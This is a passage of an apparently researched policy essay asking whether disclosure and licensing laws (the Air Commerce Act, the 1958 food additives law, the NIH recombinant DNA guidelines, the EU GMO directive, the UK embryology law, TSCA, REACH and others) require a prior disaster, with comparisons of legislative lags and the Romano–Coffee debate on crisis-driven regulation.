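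According to 王, the new policy stems from growing concern that AI could make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political support for screening to national security concerns in both parties, the industry's wish for binding rules, and biosecurity incidents. No mass attack with synthetic DNA had occurred. Companies that already screen orders have a commercial reason to want their competitors to be required to do the same, much as honest sellers of securities could benefit from a law against false prospectuses.

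Neither 2026 policy binds organizations that receive no federal money. Under the research policy, an institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report potentially dangerous work that others pay for, but a company with no federal money is only encouraged to comply. The government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop all such research, a point that Jones Day (2026) also notes. The screening policy covers only federally funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend screening to everyone, and that the text of a law to do so already exists.

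## Disclosure rules adopted without a comparable disaster

The 1954 Atomic Energy Act and the 2012 policy on pathogen research both came before the activities they covered had caused mass harm. But the government owned the reactor fuel and paid for the pathogen research, so few people could refuse its conditions. Governments have also imposed early rules on aircraft, food, genetic engineering, human embryos and industrial chemicals, mostly without such leverage over the people they regulated. Seven such rules look like exceptions to the claim that disaster comes first. The two on industrial chemicals are not exceptions, and whether some of the others are depends on how much earlier harm one disregards.

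### Aircraft and an industry that wanted regulation

In the early 1920s no federal law stopped an American from building an aeroplane and selling seats in it. Crashes were common. The *Aircraft Year Book* blamed barnstormers, travelling pilots who performed stunts and sold short rides, for 66% of the fatal accidents in 1924. The crashes hurt prospective airlines, since the public was sceptical and companies could not get liability insurance, according to Downs in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.* describes how people with commercial interests in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", though Downs considers this not quite accurate.

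The industry wanted regulation, but several bills failed, partly because manufacturers distrusted one another and defenders of states' rights distrusted federal regulation. In 1925 Congress passed the Kelly Act, which let private companies carry airmail under contract. This drew large investors into aviation, and Downs thinks it made some federal regulation inevitable.

That September the Navy airship Shenandoah crashed in a storm, killing 14 of its crew. General Billy Mitchell, an Army flyer, publicly accused the administration of criminal neglect. His allies in Congress wanted one department to run all aviation, civil and military. President Coolidge opposed this and asked the banker Dwight Morrow to lead an inquiry. Morrow's board heard 99 witnesses and recommended leaving military aviation with the Army and Navy and creating a bureau for civil flying in the Department of Commerce. Coolidge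 signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

The Shenandoah crash probably affected the timing of the Act, since Coolidge had been content to do nothing before the crash. But the debate that followed was mainly about defence, and the Senate's bill resembled earlier ones that had failed.

The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* (U.S. Congress, 1926) allowed the Secretary of Commerce to demand full particulars of an aircraft's design, the calculations behind it, and the materials and methods used to build the aircraft before registering it. The first regulations followed on 31 December and required a licence for every aircraft flying in interstate or foreign commerce, and for its pilot and mechanics. The airworthiness requirements filled only seven pages, according to General Aviation News (2011). One test required a fully loaded aircraft to fly five consecutive figures of eight around two markers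 1,500 feet apart, at a height of 1,000 feet, without rising or falling more than 200 feet.

Whether the Act is an exception depends on how one counts the crashes. Most civil crashes had killed only a few people. A civil airship that fell on a Chicago bank in 1919 killed 13, which was serious but hardly mass harm, and the Shenandoah was a Navy airship. Someone who added up all the deaths of the previous ten years could reasonably conclude that the Act was not an exception. If widely reported fatal crashes are enough, it is not an exception, because newspapers had been reporting them for years.

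The Act also required the Department of Commerce to "make public the causes of accidents", a duty the industry liked much less. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) describes how the department at first released detailed reports, then published only half-yearly statistics after companies objected. When an airliner crashed in New Mexico in September 1929, the state's senator demanded to know why. The Secretary of Commerce eventually admitted to a Senate committee that he had told an airline the causes of an accident, although the families of the dead could not find out. In January 1930 workers destroyed the wreck of another airliner within hours of a crash that killed seven people. A department supervisor had given them permission, explaining that "we are trying to sell aviation to the public".

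The department had one respectable reason for keeping its reports on aircraft accidents secret. Lawyers could use them as evidence in lawsuits, unlike the government's reports on railway accidents. Aviation companies had asked for inspections that would reassure passengers, but the government published accident information that might frighten them only after Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in the country, died with seven other people in a crash in Kansas on 31 March 1931. Johnson calls his death the focusing event for the change.

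### Food additives and the long hearings

The 1938 Act required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but not that chemicals in food were. To stop the use of an additive, the FDA had to show that the food was unsafe, as EXTOXNET's *Food Additive Safety Laws* explains. After the Second World War the number of new chemicals grew quickly, and the agency had far too few resources to test them all. FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981) says that in 1949 FDA commissioner Paul Dunbar took the problem to a friend in Congress, Frank Keefe of Wisconsin. Keefe proposed an investigation, and in June 1950 the House set up a committee under James Delaney of New York. Its hearings lasted two years.

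Additives had already hurt some people. In 1949 doctors at a Manhattan hospital suspected that a salt substitute containing lithium chloride had contributed to a patient's death, as *Time* reported, and the FDA found that heavy doses could kill. In the autumn of 1950 Halloween sweets gave children severe diarrhoea and cramps. The FDA had gone to Congress the year before, and the House had created the committee four months before Halloween. EWG's *Halloween horror led to stricter food safety law* (2025), an article from a group that campaigns against food chemicals, nevertheless calls the illnesses a wake-up call for the FDA. The suspected ingredient was an orange dye that the FDA had certified for use in food, and Congress dealt with colours in a separate law in 1960.

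Delaney (1957) was worried about chronic harm from food additives, and in *Statement by Hon. James J. Delaney* he told a House subcommittee that acute poisoning was not much of an issue. The FDA estimated that food makers were using at least 150 chemicals that nobody had definitely established as safe, and some might take twenty years to show their effects. By then, he said, doctors, scientists, consumers and the food and chemical industries all agreed that companies should test additives before using them. He acknowledged that responsible companies already did so, which may explain why they accepted a law that would impose the same cost on their competitors.

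Delaney and the industry still disagreed about what the law should contain. Delaney wanted it to cover chemicals already in use, because he saw no sense in protecting people only from new poisons. The industry wanted those chemicals exempted. Delaney also wanted the law to require that every additive be useful to the consumer, not just to the manufacturer, and to ban any additive that caused cancer.

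His demand about cancer came from a decision on Aramite, a pesticide. In 1955 the FDA ruled that no trace of it should remain on fruit and vegetables. The manufacturer, the U.S. Rubber Company, asked for a review by outside experts. They recommended allowing one part per million but also told the company to collect more evidence on whether Aramite caused cancer. The FDA followed their advice, and Delaney feared it would do the same for additives.

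The FDA opposed the cancer ban as unnecessary, since its own bill already required proof of safety. According to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the committee handling the legislation left the ban out of the bill it reported on 28 July 1958. It put the ban back before the House debate on 13 August, apparently because it wanted Delaney's support.

Under U.S. Congress' *Food Additives Amendment of 1958* (1958), a company that wanted to use a new additive had to send the government a petition containing:

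- the additive's name and, where available, its chemical identity and composition
- the proposed uses, directions and labels
- evidence that it had the intended effect, and how much was needed to produce it
- a practical way of measuring it in food
- full reports of safety investigations

The government had 90 days to decide and could extend that to 180. If it missed the deadline, the additive remained illegal. Congress thus required pre-market approval for food additives four years before it did so for drugs.

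Delaney wanted the Act to cover chemicals already in use, but it excluded substances that the government had previously approved. It also excluded any substance that qualified experts generally recognised as safe. For substances used in food before 1958, the experts could rely on experience of common use instead of scientific tests. A company that decided its ingredient was exempt did not have to tell anyone. The 1938 drug law had let companies make a similar decision about their drugs.

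The 1958 law is a fairly good exception to the pattern of disasters leading to disclosure rules, though not if any earlier harm disqualifies it. The illnesses of 1949 and 1950 were limited and do not explain when the FDA asked for help or what Congress eventually passed. The law also owed something to an earlier disaster involving drugs. Its petition closely resembles the new drug application that Congress created after the sulfanilamide deaths, and the FDA had twenty years of experience with that application by then.

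### Genetic engineering in America and Europe

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours, into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions.

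NIH turned the precautions into guidelines in June 1976. Before starting an experiment with NIH money, a scientist had to assess its dangers and propose a level of containment, and a committee at the university had to confirm that the laboratory was adequate. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited some experiments.

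Nobody in the United States or elsewhere had fallen ill from recombinant DNA when NIH issued its guidelines. They are the clearest example of a rule that came from the warnings of the people it would restrict. But they applied only to institutions that took NIH money. Congress considered bills in 1977 to extend them to companies but passed none. By then, many of the scientists who had raised the alarm thought it was exaggerated and were lobbying against legislation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did make the guidelines compulsory for everyone working in the city. NIH relaxed the guidelines considerably within a few years, as research continued without accidents.

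The European Community went further in April 1990 with Directive 90/220, which covered the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. Anyone planning a field trial had to send a national authority a description of the organism, the site, the likely effects on people and the environment, and the plans for monitoring and emergencies. The authority had 90 days to reply, and the trial could not begin without its written consent. Putting a product on the market required further consent, to which other member states could object. Companies could ask to keep information confidential, except for the description of the organism, the purpose and location of the release, and the assessment of its effects.

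No injury prompted the European law. Green parties and environmental groups objected to releasing organisms that nobody could retrieve, and some people objected to altering living things at all. Denmark had passed its own law in 1986, and German politicians were considering one. The European Commission feared that different national rules would divide the common market, so it proposed a single procedure in 1988. Some businesses also needed a law before they could operate. In November 1989 a court in the German state of Hesse stopped the chemical company Hoechst from running a plant that would make insulin with modified bacteria, because no statute expressly allowed genetic engineering. Germany passed one the following year.

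In late 1989, contaminated batches of the food supplement tryptophan poisoned more than a thousand Americans and killed dozens. The Japanese company that made it had used genetically modified bacteria. The poisonings cannot explain the directive, because the Commission had made its proposal more than a year earlier and investigators have never established that the modification caused the contamination. Under the loose test, they would still count as a prior catastrophe simply because they came before the directive.

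### Embryo research in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. The technique also allowed scientists to study human embryos in a laboratory, which no British law regulated. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Two years later the committee recommended a licensing authority and a limit of 14 days on keeping an embryo alive for research.

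Opponents of abortion wanted a complete ban on embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill by Enoch Powell that would have prevented such research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available for it. The vote frightened scientists, and researchers and patients campaigned for a law allowing supervised research. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in the same year. In April 1990 the Commons supported research by 364 votes to 193.

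The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence. To get one, a clinic or laboratory had to describe its premises, name a person responsible for them and explain the proposed work. For research, the new licensing authority also had to be satisfied that the project needed human embryos and served one of a few listed purposes, such as treating infertility. No licence could allow an embryo to be grown for more than 14 days.

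No patient had suffered the kind of harm that usually leads to a safety law. Some people believed a catastrophe was taking place, because they considered destroying an embryo equivalent to killing a person. On that view, the Act followed mass harm in the strict sense. Parliament evidently disagreed, since it allowed the research to continue. For those who share Parliament's view, the Act is an exception in both senses.

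### Two chemical laws that fail the test

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of October 1976 seems at first to have been passed before any comparable disaster. It required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The notice covered the chemical's identity and uses, the amount the company expected to make, the workers who would be exposed, and any test results the company had. If the EPA took no action within the waiting period, which it could extend to 180 days, the company could start production.

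Several chemical scandals preceded the Act. In 1973 a Michigan company mistakenly sent farmers a flame retardant instead of a feed supplement. Farmers had to destroy tens of thousands of cattle, and much of the state's population ate contaminated food. In 1975 doctors found that workers making the insecticide Kepone in Hopewell, Virginia, had tremors and other nerve damage, and the state closed the James River to fishing. PCBs, oily liquids used in electrical equipment, had contaminated the Hudson River, and Congress was worried enough about them to name them in the Act and ban most of their manufacture and use.

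A bill had been pending since 1971, when a White House council called for a law on toxic chemicals. Both chambers passed versions in 1972 and 1973 but could not agree, largely because they disputed how many new chemicals companies should have to report before making them. The duty to notify had been proposed before the scandals, but the scandals helped break the deadlock, and PCBs had already been among the council's concerns. The Act is therefore not an exception in either sense.

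The duty to notify would not have prevented any of these cases. PCBs and Kepone had been on the market for many years, and the Act required notice only of new chemicals or significant new uses. It left about 60,000 existing chemicals on sale without review. A notice would not have stopped somebody from loading the wrong bags in Michigan either. The Act did not require a company to test a new chemical before notifying the EPA, whereas the 1938 law had in effect required tests of new drugs. The EPA estimated in 2005 that only about 15% of notices contained any health or safety test data. In 2016, Congress replaced the waiting period with a rule that production cannot begin until the EPA has ruled on the chemical's risk.

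The European Union's 2006 chemicals law, known as REACH, was partly an answer to the same weakness. Since 1981 European companies had had to notify governments before selling a new chemical, but about 100,000 older chemicals were exempt. In 2001 the European Commission pointed out that these older chemicals made up more than 99% of the volume on sale. The rules also gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals instead of developing better ones.

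Under REACH, a company must register any substance it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. The registration file describes the substance's properties, uses and hazards, and must include a safety assessment if the quantity is ten tonnes or more. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete, and the company may start making or importing the substance after three weeks if it hears no objection. Companies had to register older substances in stages ending in 2018. The chemical industry fought the proposal for these rules, and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany warned the Commission in 2003 about their cost.

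REACH is better evidence that a law can follow a slow disaster without a focusing event than that a law can pass without a disaster. No sudden accident preceded it, but the Commission's case for the law cited asbestos and benzene, which cause cancer, and asbestos was killing thousands of Europeans a year when the law passed. Those deaths meet the strict definition if asbestos counts as the same kind of product as other industrial substances, which is how the Commission treated it.

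### What took the place of a disaster

| Rule | Exception in the strict sense? | Exception in the loose sense? | What helped it pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Yes, unless one adds up the deaths from many crashes | No | Companies wanted public confidence |
| Food Additives Amendment, 1958 | Yes | No | The FDA asked for help, and drug law supplied a model |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Scientists raised the alarm, and NIH controlled the money |
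| EU directive on modified organisms, 1990 | Yes | Yes, unless the tryptophan poisonings count | Public controversy, and the wish for a common market |
| British embryology law, 1990 | Yes, unless destroying embryos counts as killing | Yes, with the same qualification | Moral controversy, and scientists' fear of a ban |
| US chemicals law, 1976 | No | No | Chemical scandals ended a deadlock |
| REACH, 2006 | No | No | Slow harm from asbestos and other older chemicals |

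Five of the seven rules are therefore exceptions under the strict test, but only three are exceptions under the loose test, and two of those three need a qualification. Because the seven were selected as likely exceptions, they show that governments can act before a disaster but not how often they do.

In most of these five cases, the people who would have to file the information had come to want a rule, or at least to accept one. Airlines could not sell tickets to frightened passengers. British embryologists had seen how close Parliament came to banning their work. Hoechst had built an insulin plant it could not use. Responsible food companies were already paying for tests. Much of the opposition had weakened because the lack of a law was hurting the industry or the researchers, whereas after a disaster, opposing a law often becomes too embarrassing. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act fits this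 pattern, since companies needed licensing before they could own reactors.

Support for regulation from the people it would affect has limits. Aviation companies turned against the publication of accident reports as soon as the reports threatened their sales. American biologists supported guidelines they had helped write, then lobbied against a statute. People who ask for regulation usually want a particular version of it, and the information they are willing to disclose may not be what the public most needs.

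NIH's control of research grants also helped, as the government's control of grants did with its 2012 pathogen policy, but the guidelines applied only where NIH provided funding.

Moral controversy produced stricter laws than commercial interest did. The European directive and the British Act both required explicit permission and applied to private companies as well as universities. The European directive was adopted without a scandal, but a later scandal over beef, which did not involve genetic engineering, helped make it even stricter in practice. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Europeans then grew much more suspicious of assurances about food, and from late 1998 until 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified products.

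### Whether the early rules were weaker

Several of these rules were narrow. The Air Commerce Act did not require federal licensing for flights within a single state, and it let the government demand design details only for aircraft whose owners first applied more than eight months after the Act passed. The food additives law did not cover most existing ingredients, and the NIH guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

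Disclosure rules adopted without a comparable disaster were not consistently weaker than laws passed after one. The food additives law of 1958 required approval, while the 1938 drug law, passed after the sulfanilamide deaths, imposed only a waiting period. The chemicals law of 1976, passed after several scandals, required less evidence than either. Laws that followed disasters also exempted older products. Congress exempted existing medicines in 1938 and let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market in 1976.

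The size of the existing industry seems to explain the exemptions better than whether a disaster came first. By 1958 thousands of food companies relied on chemicals they had used for years, and they had a strong reason to oppose a law requiring them to prove each one safe. When the European Community adopted its directive, hardly anyone was selling genetically modified crops, so almost no established product needed an exemption. The British Act covered a small number of clinics and laboratories, most of which had already been applying for voluntary licences.

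## What the cases share and whether disasters caused the laws

Several disclosure rules passed without a comparable disaster, so a disaster is not necessary for such a rule to pass. The disasters in the six main cases may still have caused the laws that followed, or may only have preceded them.

### The six cases side by side

Each lag in the table ends on the day the president signed the law. The starting dates are 14 October 1937, when the FDA heard of the sulfanilamide deaths; 15 July 1962, when the *Washington Post* published the story of Frances Kelsey; 2 June 2004, when New York sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine; 28 October 1929, when the market crashed; and 18 September 2001, when the first anthrax letters were postmarked.

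| Event | Rules already in force | Was a bill waiting? | Time to enactment | What was added | Would it have prevented the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | Ban on mislabelled and substandard drugs | Yes, since 1933, but with no duty to file | 254 days | Safety file and 60-day waiting period | Probably, if the company had filed and the FDA had read the file |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Safety file and waiting period | Yes, since 1961 | 87 days | Approval, proof of efficacy, controls on trials | Mostly not, but the FDA could have traced the trial tablets sooner |
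| Hidden trial results, 2004 | Results went to the FDA, and a registry existed for patients | No, but researchers had proposed a full registry in 1986 | 1,212 days | Public registration and results | Largely for paroxetine, hardly for Vioxx |
| Stock market crash, 1929 | State licensing laws | A similar bill had failed after 1919 | 1,307 days (43 months) | Federal registration, 20-day waiting period, liability | Not the crash, but perhaps some losses on new bonds |
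| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Safety analysis and two-step licence, since 1954 | The NRC could act under existing law | No new licensing law | Evacuation plans, stricter operator training | Better training might have, but the plans would not |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Registration for transfers of pathogens | A proposal dated from 1999 | 267 days | Registration for possession, checks on staff | Almost certainly not, if the government identified the right man |

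The lags depend heavily on the starting date. The 1962 amendments took 87 days counting from a newspaper story about thalidomide, but 314 days counting from 30 November 1961, when Merrell told the FDA that the drug was coming off the German market. For most of the 227 days in between, officials and some members of Congress knew about the deformed babies, yet Kefauver's opponents still gutted his bill.

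The long lag for securities is misleading in a different way. Roosevelt signed the Securities Act 84 days after taking office, so Congress moved about as fast in 1933 as it did after the *Post*'s story in 1962. For most of the 43-month lag, the president did not want a large federal programme. The trial-results law similarly had to wait for a must-pass bill.

Congress acted within nine months on sulfanilamide, thalidomide and anthrax. In each case, people knew which substance had caused the harm, and a bill or proposal already existed. After the crash, legislators could not agree on what had gone wrong. This may explain the difference in speed, but five delays are too few to establish it.

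Some duties also began to bind only after enactment. Balleisen estimated in a 2014 conference presentation, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, that the whole process of regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more. The duty to post trial results, for example, took full effect only in January 2018, more than 13 years after the paroxetine suit.

Only the 1938 rule would probably have prevented the event that led to it. This suggests that legislators often used a disaster to pass laws they already wanted, though those laws could still be useful.

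### Disasters that led to no law

The popular histories include these six events because a law or a major change in regulation followed each. Such a list cannot show how often disasters produce laws, because it would look the same if governments had ignored a hundred other disasters.

In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this problem in their own work. The chapter closes *Policy Shock*, a volume on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The contributors mainly wanted to know how crises change rules, not whether they do, so they studied cases in which some regulatory change typically followed. The chapter quotes Carpenter and Sin's complaint that the link between crises and regulation is so widely accepted that it remains "virtually unexamined".

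Balleisen and colleagues mention mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant regulatory change. Katrina is debatable, since Congress reorganised the federal disaster agency the following year. Balleisen's earlier presentation treated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as an uncertain case that may have led only to limited or cosmetic change. The chapter also gives an example of regulatory change without a preceding crisis, the 1990 programme to reduce acid rain.

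Other disasters involving drugs, food and pathogens led to no disclosure law. The slimming drug dinitrophenol killed and blinded people in the 1930s, but Congress did not require safety tests in response. The 1984 salmonella attack in Oregon made 751 people ill and led to no new rule. Contaminated tryptophan killed dozens of Americans in 1989. In 1994 Congress nevertheless confirmed that companies could sell dietary supplements without first proving them safe, although they had to notify the FDA of certain new ingredients.

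Balleisen listed several factors that might separate significant change from cosmetic change, including the severity of the harm, clear villains and victims, a persuasive account of what happened, repeated events, and how far the government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked. The Oregon attack had villains and hundreds of victims, but there was no stalled bill on selling bacteria. In 1962 there were few American victims, but Kefauver had spent years preparing a bill. These examples suggest that having a bill ready matters more than the number of people hurt, but it would be easy to pick others that suggest the opposite.

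How serious an event seems also depends on what people are used to. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, a presentation for the same project, pointed out that a safer society may find a given accident more scandalous. If so, the number of deaths would be a poor guide to which disasters produce laws, as Birkland found for the number of people affected. Wiener also listed eight kinds of response to a crisis, and better information, including disclosure, was only part of one of them. Governments can also replace officials, raise penalties, reorganise agencies or pay for research, so a disaster may produce a law that doesn't require disclosure.

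### Counting crises and laws separately

A fairer test is to compile a list of disasters and a list of laws independently, then compare their dates. Researchers have come closest to this in finance, where price falls and bank failures are well recorded.

Banner's survey of securities regulation lists falls in English prices in 1720, 1733–34, 1746–48, 1753–56, 1758–62 and the early 1770s. Parliament considered new rules in the early 1720s, 1733–34, 1746, 1756, 1771 and 1773, so five of the six falls led to at least a proposal. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The periods from the start of each fall to two years after its end cover about 30 years of the century. If Parliament had considered new rules at six random times, the chance that all six would land in those periods is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. The proposals of 1771 and 1773 may have been a single episode, but counting them as one raises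 the chance only to about 0.24%.

Banner argues that a crash removes the opposition to restricting speculators. Critics have called for restrictions since the 1690s, complaining that speculators manipulate prices, bend public policy to suit themselves and draw money and labour away from useful work. One wrote in 1697 that traders were too busy outwitting each other to attend to their proper callings. These complaints were constant, so they cannot explain why the laws passed when they did, as falling prices can.

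However, most of the rules in Banner's account restricted trading, so they are less relevant to disclosure. Losses give people an obvious motive to punish speculators, but not to make companies disclose their finances. The Kansas law of 1911 and the federal disclosure bill of 1919 came out of complaints about swindlers, and those complaints did not depend on a crash.

In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), Yale law professor Roberta Romano tested the pattern on American banking. She took a list of important banking laws from the federal agency that insures deposits, and the dates of three banking crises (1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10) from work by economists. She classed a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Ten of the 25 laws passed between 1927 and 2010 were crisis-driven.

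The crisis periods, with the two years added, cover 21 of those 84 years. Congress therefore passed 0.48 important banking laws a year during and just after crises, and 0.24 a year the rest of the time. A crisis roughly doubled the rate, but most of the laws still came at other times, so it isn't true that governments act only after a disaster.

One of Romano's statistical tests adds little to this. It shows that the crisis-driven laws cluster in time, which was almost guaranteed because she defined them by their dates. Her regression on all 25 laws together avoids this problem and also shows that a law was significantly more likely in crisis years.

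Trebbi (2024), commenting on Romano's paper, objected to her choice of crises. A Harvard database lists 12 American crises between 1915 and 2016, including currency and inflation crises, and Romano used only the three in banking. If crises in general lead Congress to legislate, the other nine should have produced laws too. Romano says she kept to banking to make the analysis manageable. That is reasonable for a study of banking law, but it doesn't show how many financial crises Congress ignored.

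*Corporate Scandals and Regulation* uses a much larger sample of more than 2,000 scandals in 26 countries over more than 200 years. According to an Institute for New Economic Thinking article on a 200-year analysis of this kind, regulators respond to scandals, but the new rules do not measurably reduce later misconduct. New rules were followed by more fraud, which the article attributes partly to companies moving their activities to unregulated areas. New rules may also make more conduct illegal or make fraud easier to detect, which would raise the number of known scandals even if companies behaved better.

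### Speeding up a bill

A disaster can speed up an existing bill, change its contents, or prompt a duty that nobody had proposed. Most of the evidence is for faster passage, although people who say that a disaster "led to" a law often mean that it prompted a new duty.

The 1962 amendments are the clearest example of a disaster leading to a law. Kefauver's bill was in serious trouble in early summer, but both houses passed a strong version unanimously in October. The anthrax letters probably had a similar effect on the proposal to control possession of pathogens, although the September 11 attacks make it hard to be sure. The case is weaker for the 1938 law. The drug bill and its successors took 1,839 days to become law, and 1,585 of those days had already passed when the FDA heard about the elixir. The bill might have passed that year even without the disaster, because the quarrel over advertising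 had ended.

A scandal can also break a deadlock without any mass harm. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) examines how this happened with the 1906 Food and Drugs Act, which Congress replaced in 1938. Senator Paddock of Nebraska had introduced a food bill in 1890, and for the next 16 years every version threatened some trade. Cottonseed oil producers stopped Paddock's bill in the House because hog farmers wanted to use it against lard mixed with cottonseed oil. Makers of two rival baking powders each fought any wording that might favour the other. Whiskey blenders feared that labels would reveal their trade secrets, and newspapers did not want to lose advertisements for patent medicines (remedies sold directly to the public).

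In the autumn of 1905, *Collier's* magazine published articles by Samuel Hopkins Adams on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. Women's groups and others then sent Congress many petitions. Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which described spoiled meat, added to the anger and led more directly to a separate law on meat inspection. Scientists disagreed about the risks of preservatives, and Law and Libecap report little evidence that processed food had poisoned people on a large scale.

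Law and Libecap compared two Senate votes. In March 1903, 32% of senators voted to consider a bill very similar to the eventual Act. In February 1906, after the articles, 71% voted for the Act. Law and Libecap also estimated how a senator's vote depended on the interests in his state. In 1903, senators from states with large patent-medicine industries were significantly less likely to vote yes. By 1906 this effect was no longer significant, while senators from states where the Woman's Christian Temperance Union was strong had become significantly more likely to vote yes.

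These results fit the theory that the articles made it politically risky to side with the medicine makers, but they are not strong evidence for it. The 1903 vote was only about whether to take up a bill, and an election came before the second vote. The estimated effect of the temperance union rose from 1.30 to 3.87, but the standard error of that increase is about 1.6 if the two votes are treated as independent, so the increase could be due to chance. The 16 years of failed bills are better evidence, because so many earlier attempts had faced the same opponents.

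The scandal did not ensure that the law worked. Sellers of patent medicines moved around and were hard to prosecute. From 1912, the government also had to prove fraud to convict them for false claims about what their products could cure. Law and Libecap conclude that the agency never successfully regulated the industry that had caused the outcry.

### Changing a bill and creating a duty

Evidence that disasters change the content of laws is stronger, because one can compare the drafts. The sulfanilamide deaths led legislators to add a filing requirement to a bill that had none. Thalidomide led Senator Javits to add the clause on patients' consent. The losses of the 1920s persuaded the drafters of the Securities Act to cover bonds, which the 1919 bill had left out. Each case revealed a specific gap in the rules that had allowed the harm.

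None of the six events created a disclosure duty where no rules or proposals had existed before. The sulfanilamide deaths came closest, since no earlier draft of the drug bill had required companies to file anything. But Congress had imposed a similar waiting period on securities four years earlier, and the bill's drafters had considered licensing and rejected it as impractical. The paroxetine suit came before any bill on trial results, but 18 years after Simes proposed a registry. The nuclear industry was already among the most closely regulated in the country when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

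Most of the ideas behind the rules would have existed without the disasters, so it is misleading to treat the disasters as the origin of the rules. Some of the bills would probably still have passed, but later or in a weaker form. It is impossible to say how much later. The 1938 bill might have passed after only a few more weeks, while the 1962 bill might not have had another chance for many years.

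### Whether laws made in a crisis are bad laws

Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that laws passed after crises tend to be poor. Legislators who want to be re-elected cannot be seen to do nothing, so they act before anyone understands what caused the crisis. To pass something quickly, they pick up old proposals designed for other problems. Because the American system makes laws hard to repeal, the mistakes last for years.

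Romano's main examples are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the global financial crisis. Sarbanes-Oxley required independent audit committees and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. According to Romano, researchers had found little evidence that such measures improved companies' performance or prevented bad audits. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of the Act's costly audit requirements. Dodd-Frank was 848 pages long, compared with 37 for the Banking Act of 1933. It required agencies to write 400 rules, and they had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

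Romano's 2024 paper also counts words in banking laws. Crisis-driven laws contained an average of 1,220 restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must", compared with 339 in other banking laws. They had nearly three times as many conditional terms, such as "if" and "unless", which Romano uses to measure complexity. Trebbi doubts that such counts measure how strict a law is. Nor do they measure whether a law is bad, and Romano accepts that large, complicated banks may need complicated rules.

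John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks reformers have little choice but to act after a crisis. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large, scattered groups organise badly. Millions of investors each have a small interest in better rules, while a few financial companies have a large interest in stopping them and far more money to spend on it. A crisis temporarily gives political entrepreneurs a reason to take on the work of organising investors. Once it fades, the companies regain their influence, agencies write weaker rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and Congress eventually cuts the law back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He agrees that reform laws often contain flaws but thinks legislators and regulators usually remove them quickly in the second half of the cycle.

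The 15 banking laws that Congress passed outside crises don't necessarily contradict Coffee, because they may not be the kind of reform he means. On average they were much less restrictive, and some of them loosened the rules.

Romano also disputes the cycle. She counted restrictive words in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2015 and found a long rise with a few short dips, the largest in the late 1990s. Large banks may lose interest in repeal once they have paid to comply. She quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who said that heavy regulation acted as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business. Her findings are good evidence that rules seldom disappear, but weaker evidence against Coffee's claim about enforcement, because an agency can stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* finds some truth both in Romano's account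 of hasty laws and in the view that regulation weakens as memories of a crisis fade.

The older cases partly support each of them. Romano's argument depends on legislators not knowing what caused the crisis. That is often true in finance, but chemists identified the poison in the elixir within days, and section 505 dealt with the problem directly. The efficacy rule of 1962 fits her account better, because Kefauver had designed it to save patients money and Congress passed it after a scandal over birth defects.

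Congress corrected some flaws quickly, as Coffee would expect. It changed the harsh damages rule in the Securities Act after little more than a year, but it left the sixty-day waiting period for drugs in place for 24 years and replaced it only after thalidomide. Officials took nine years to decide whether companies had to publish the results of trials of unapproved drugs.

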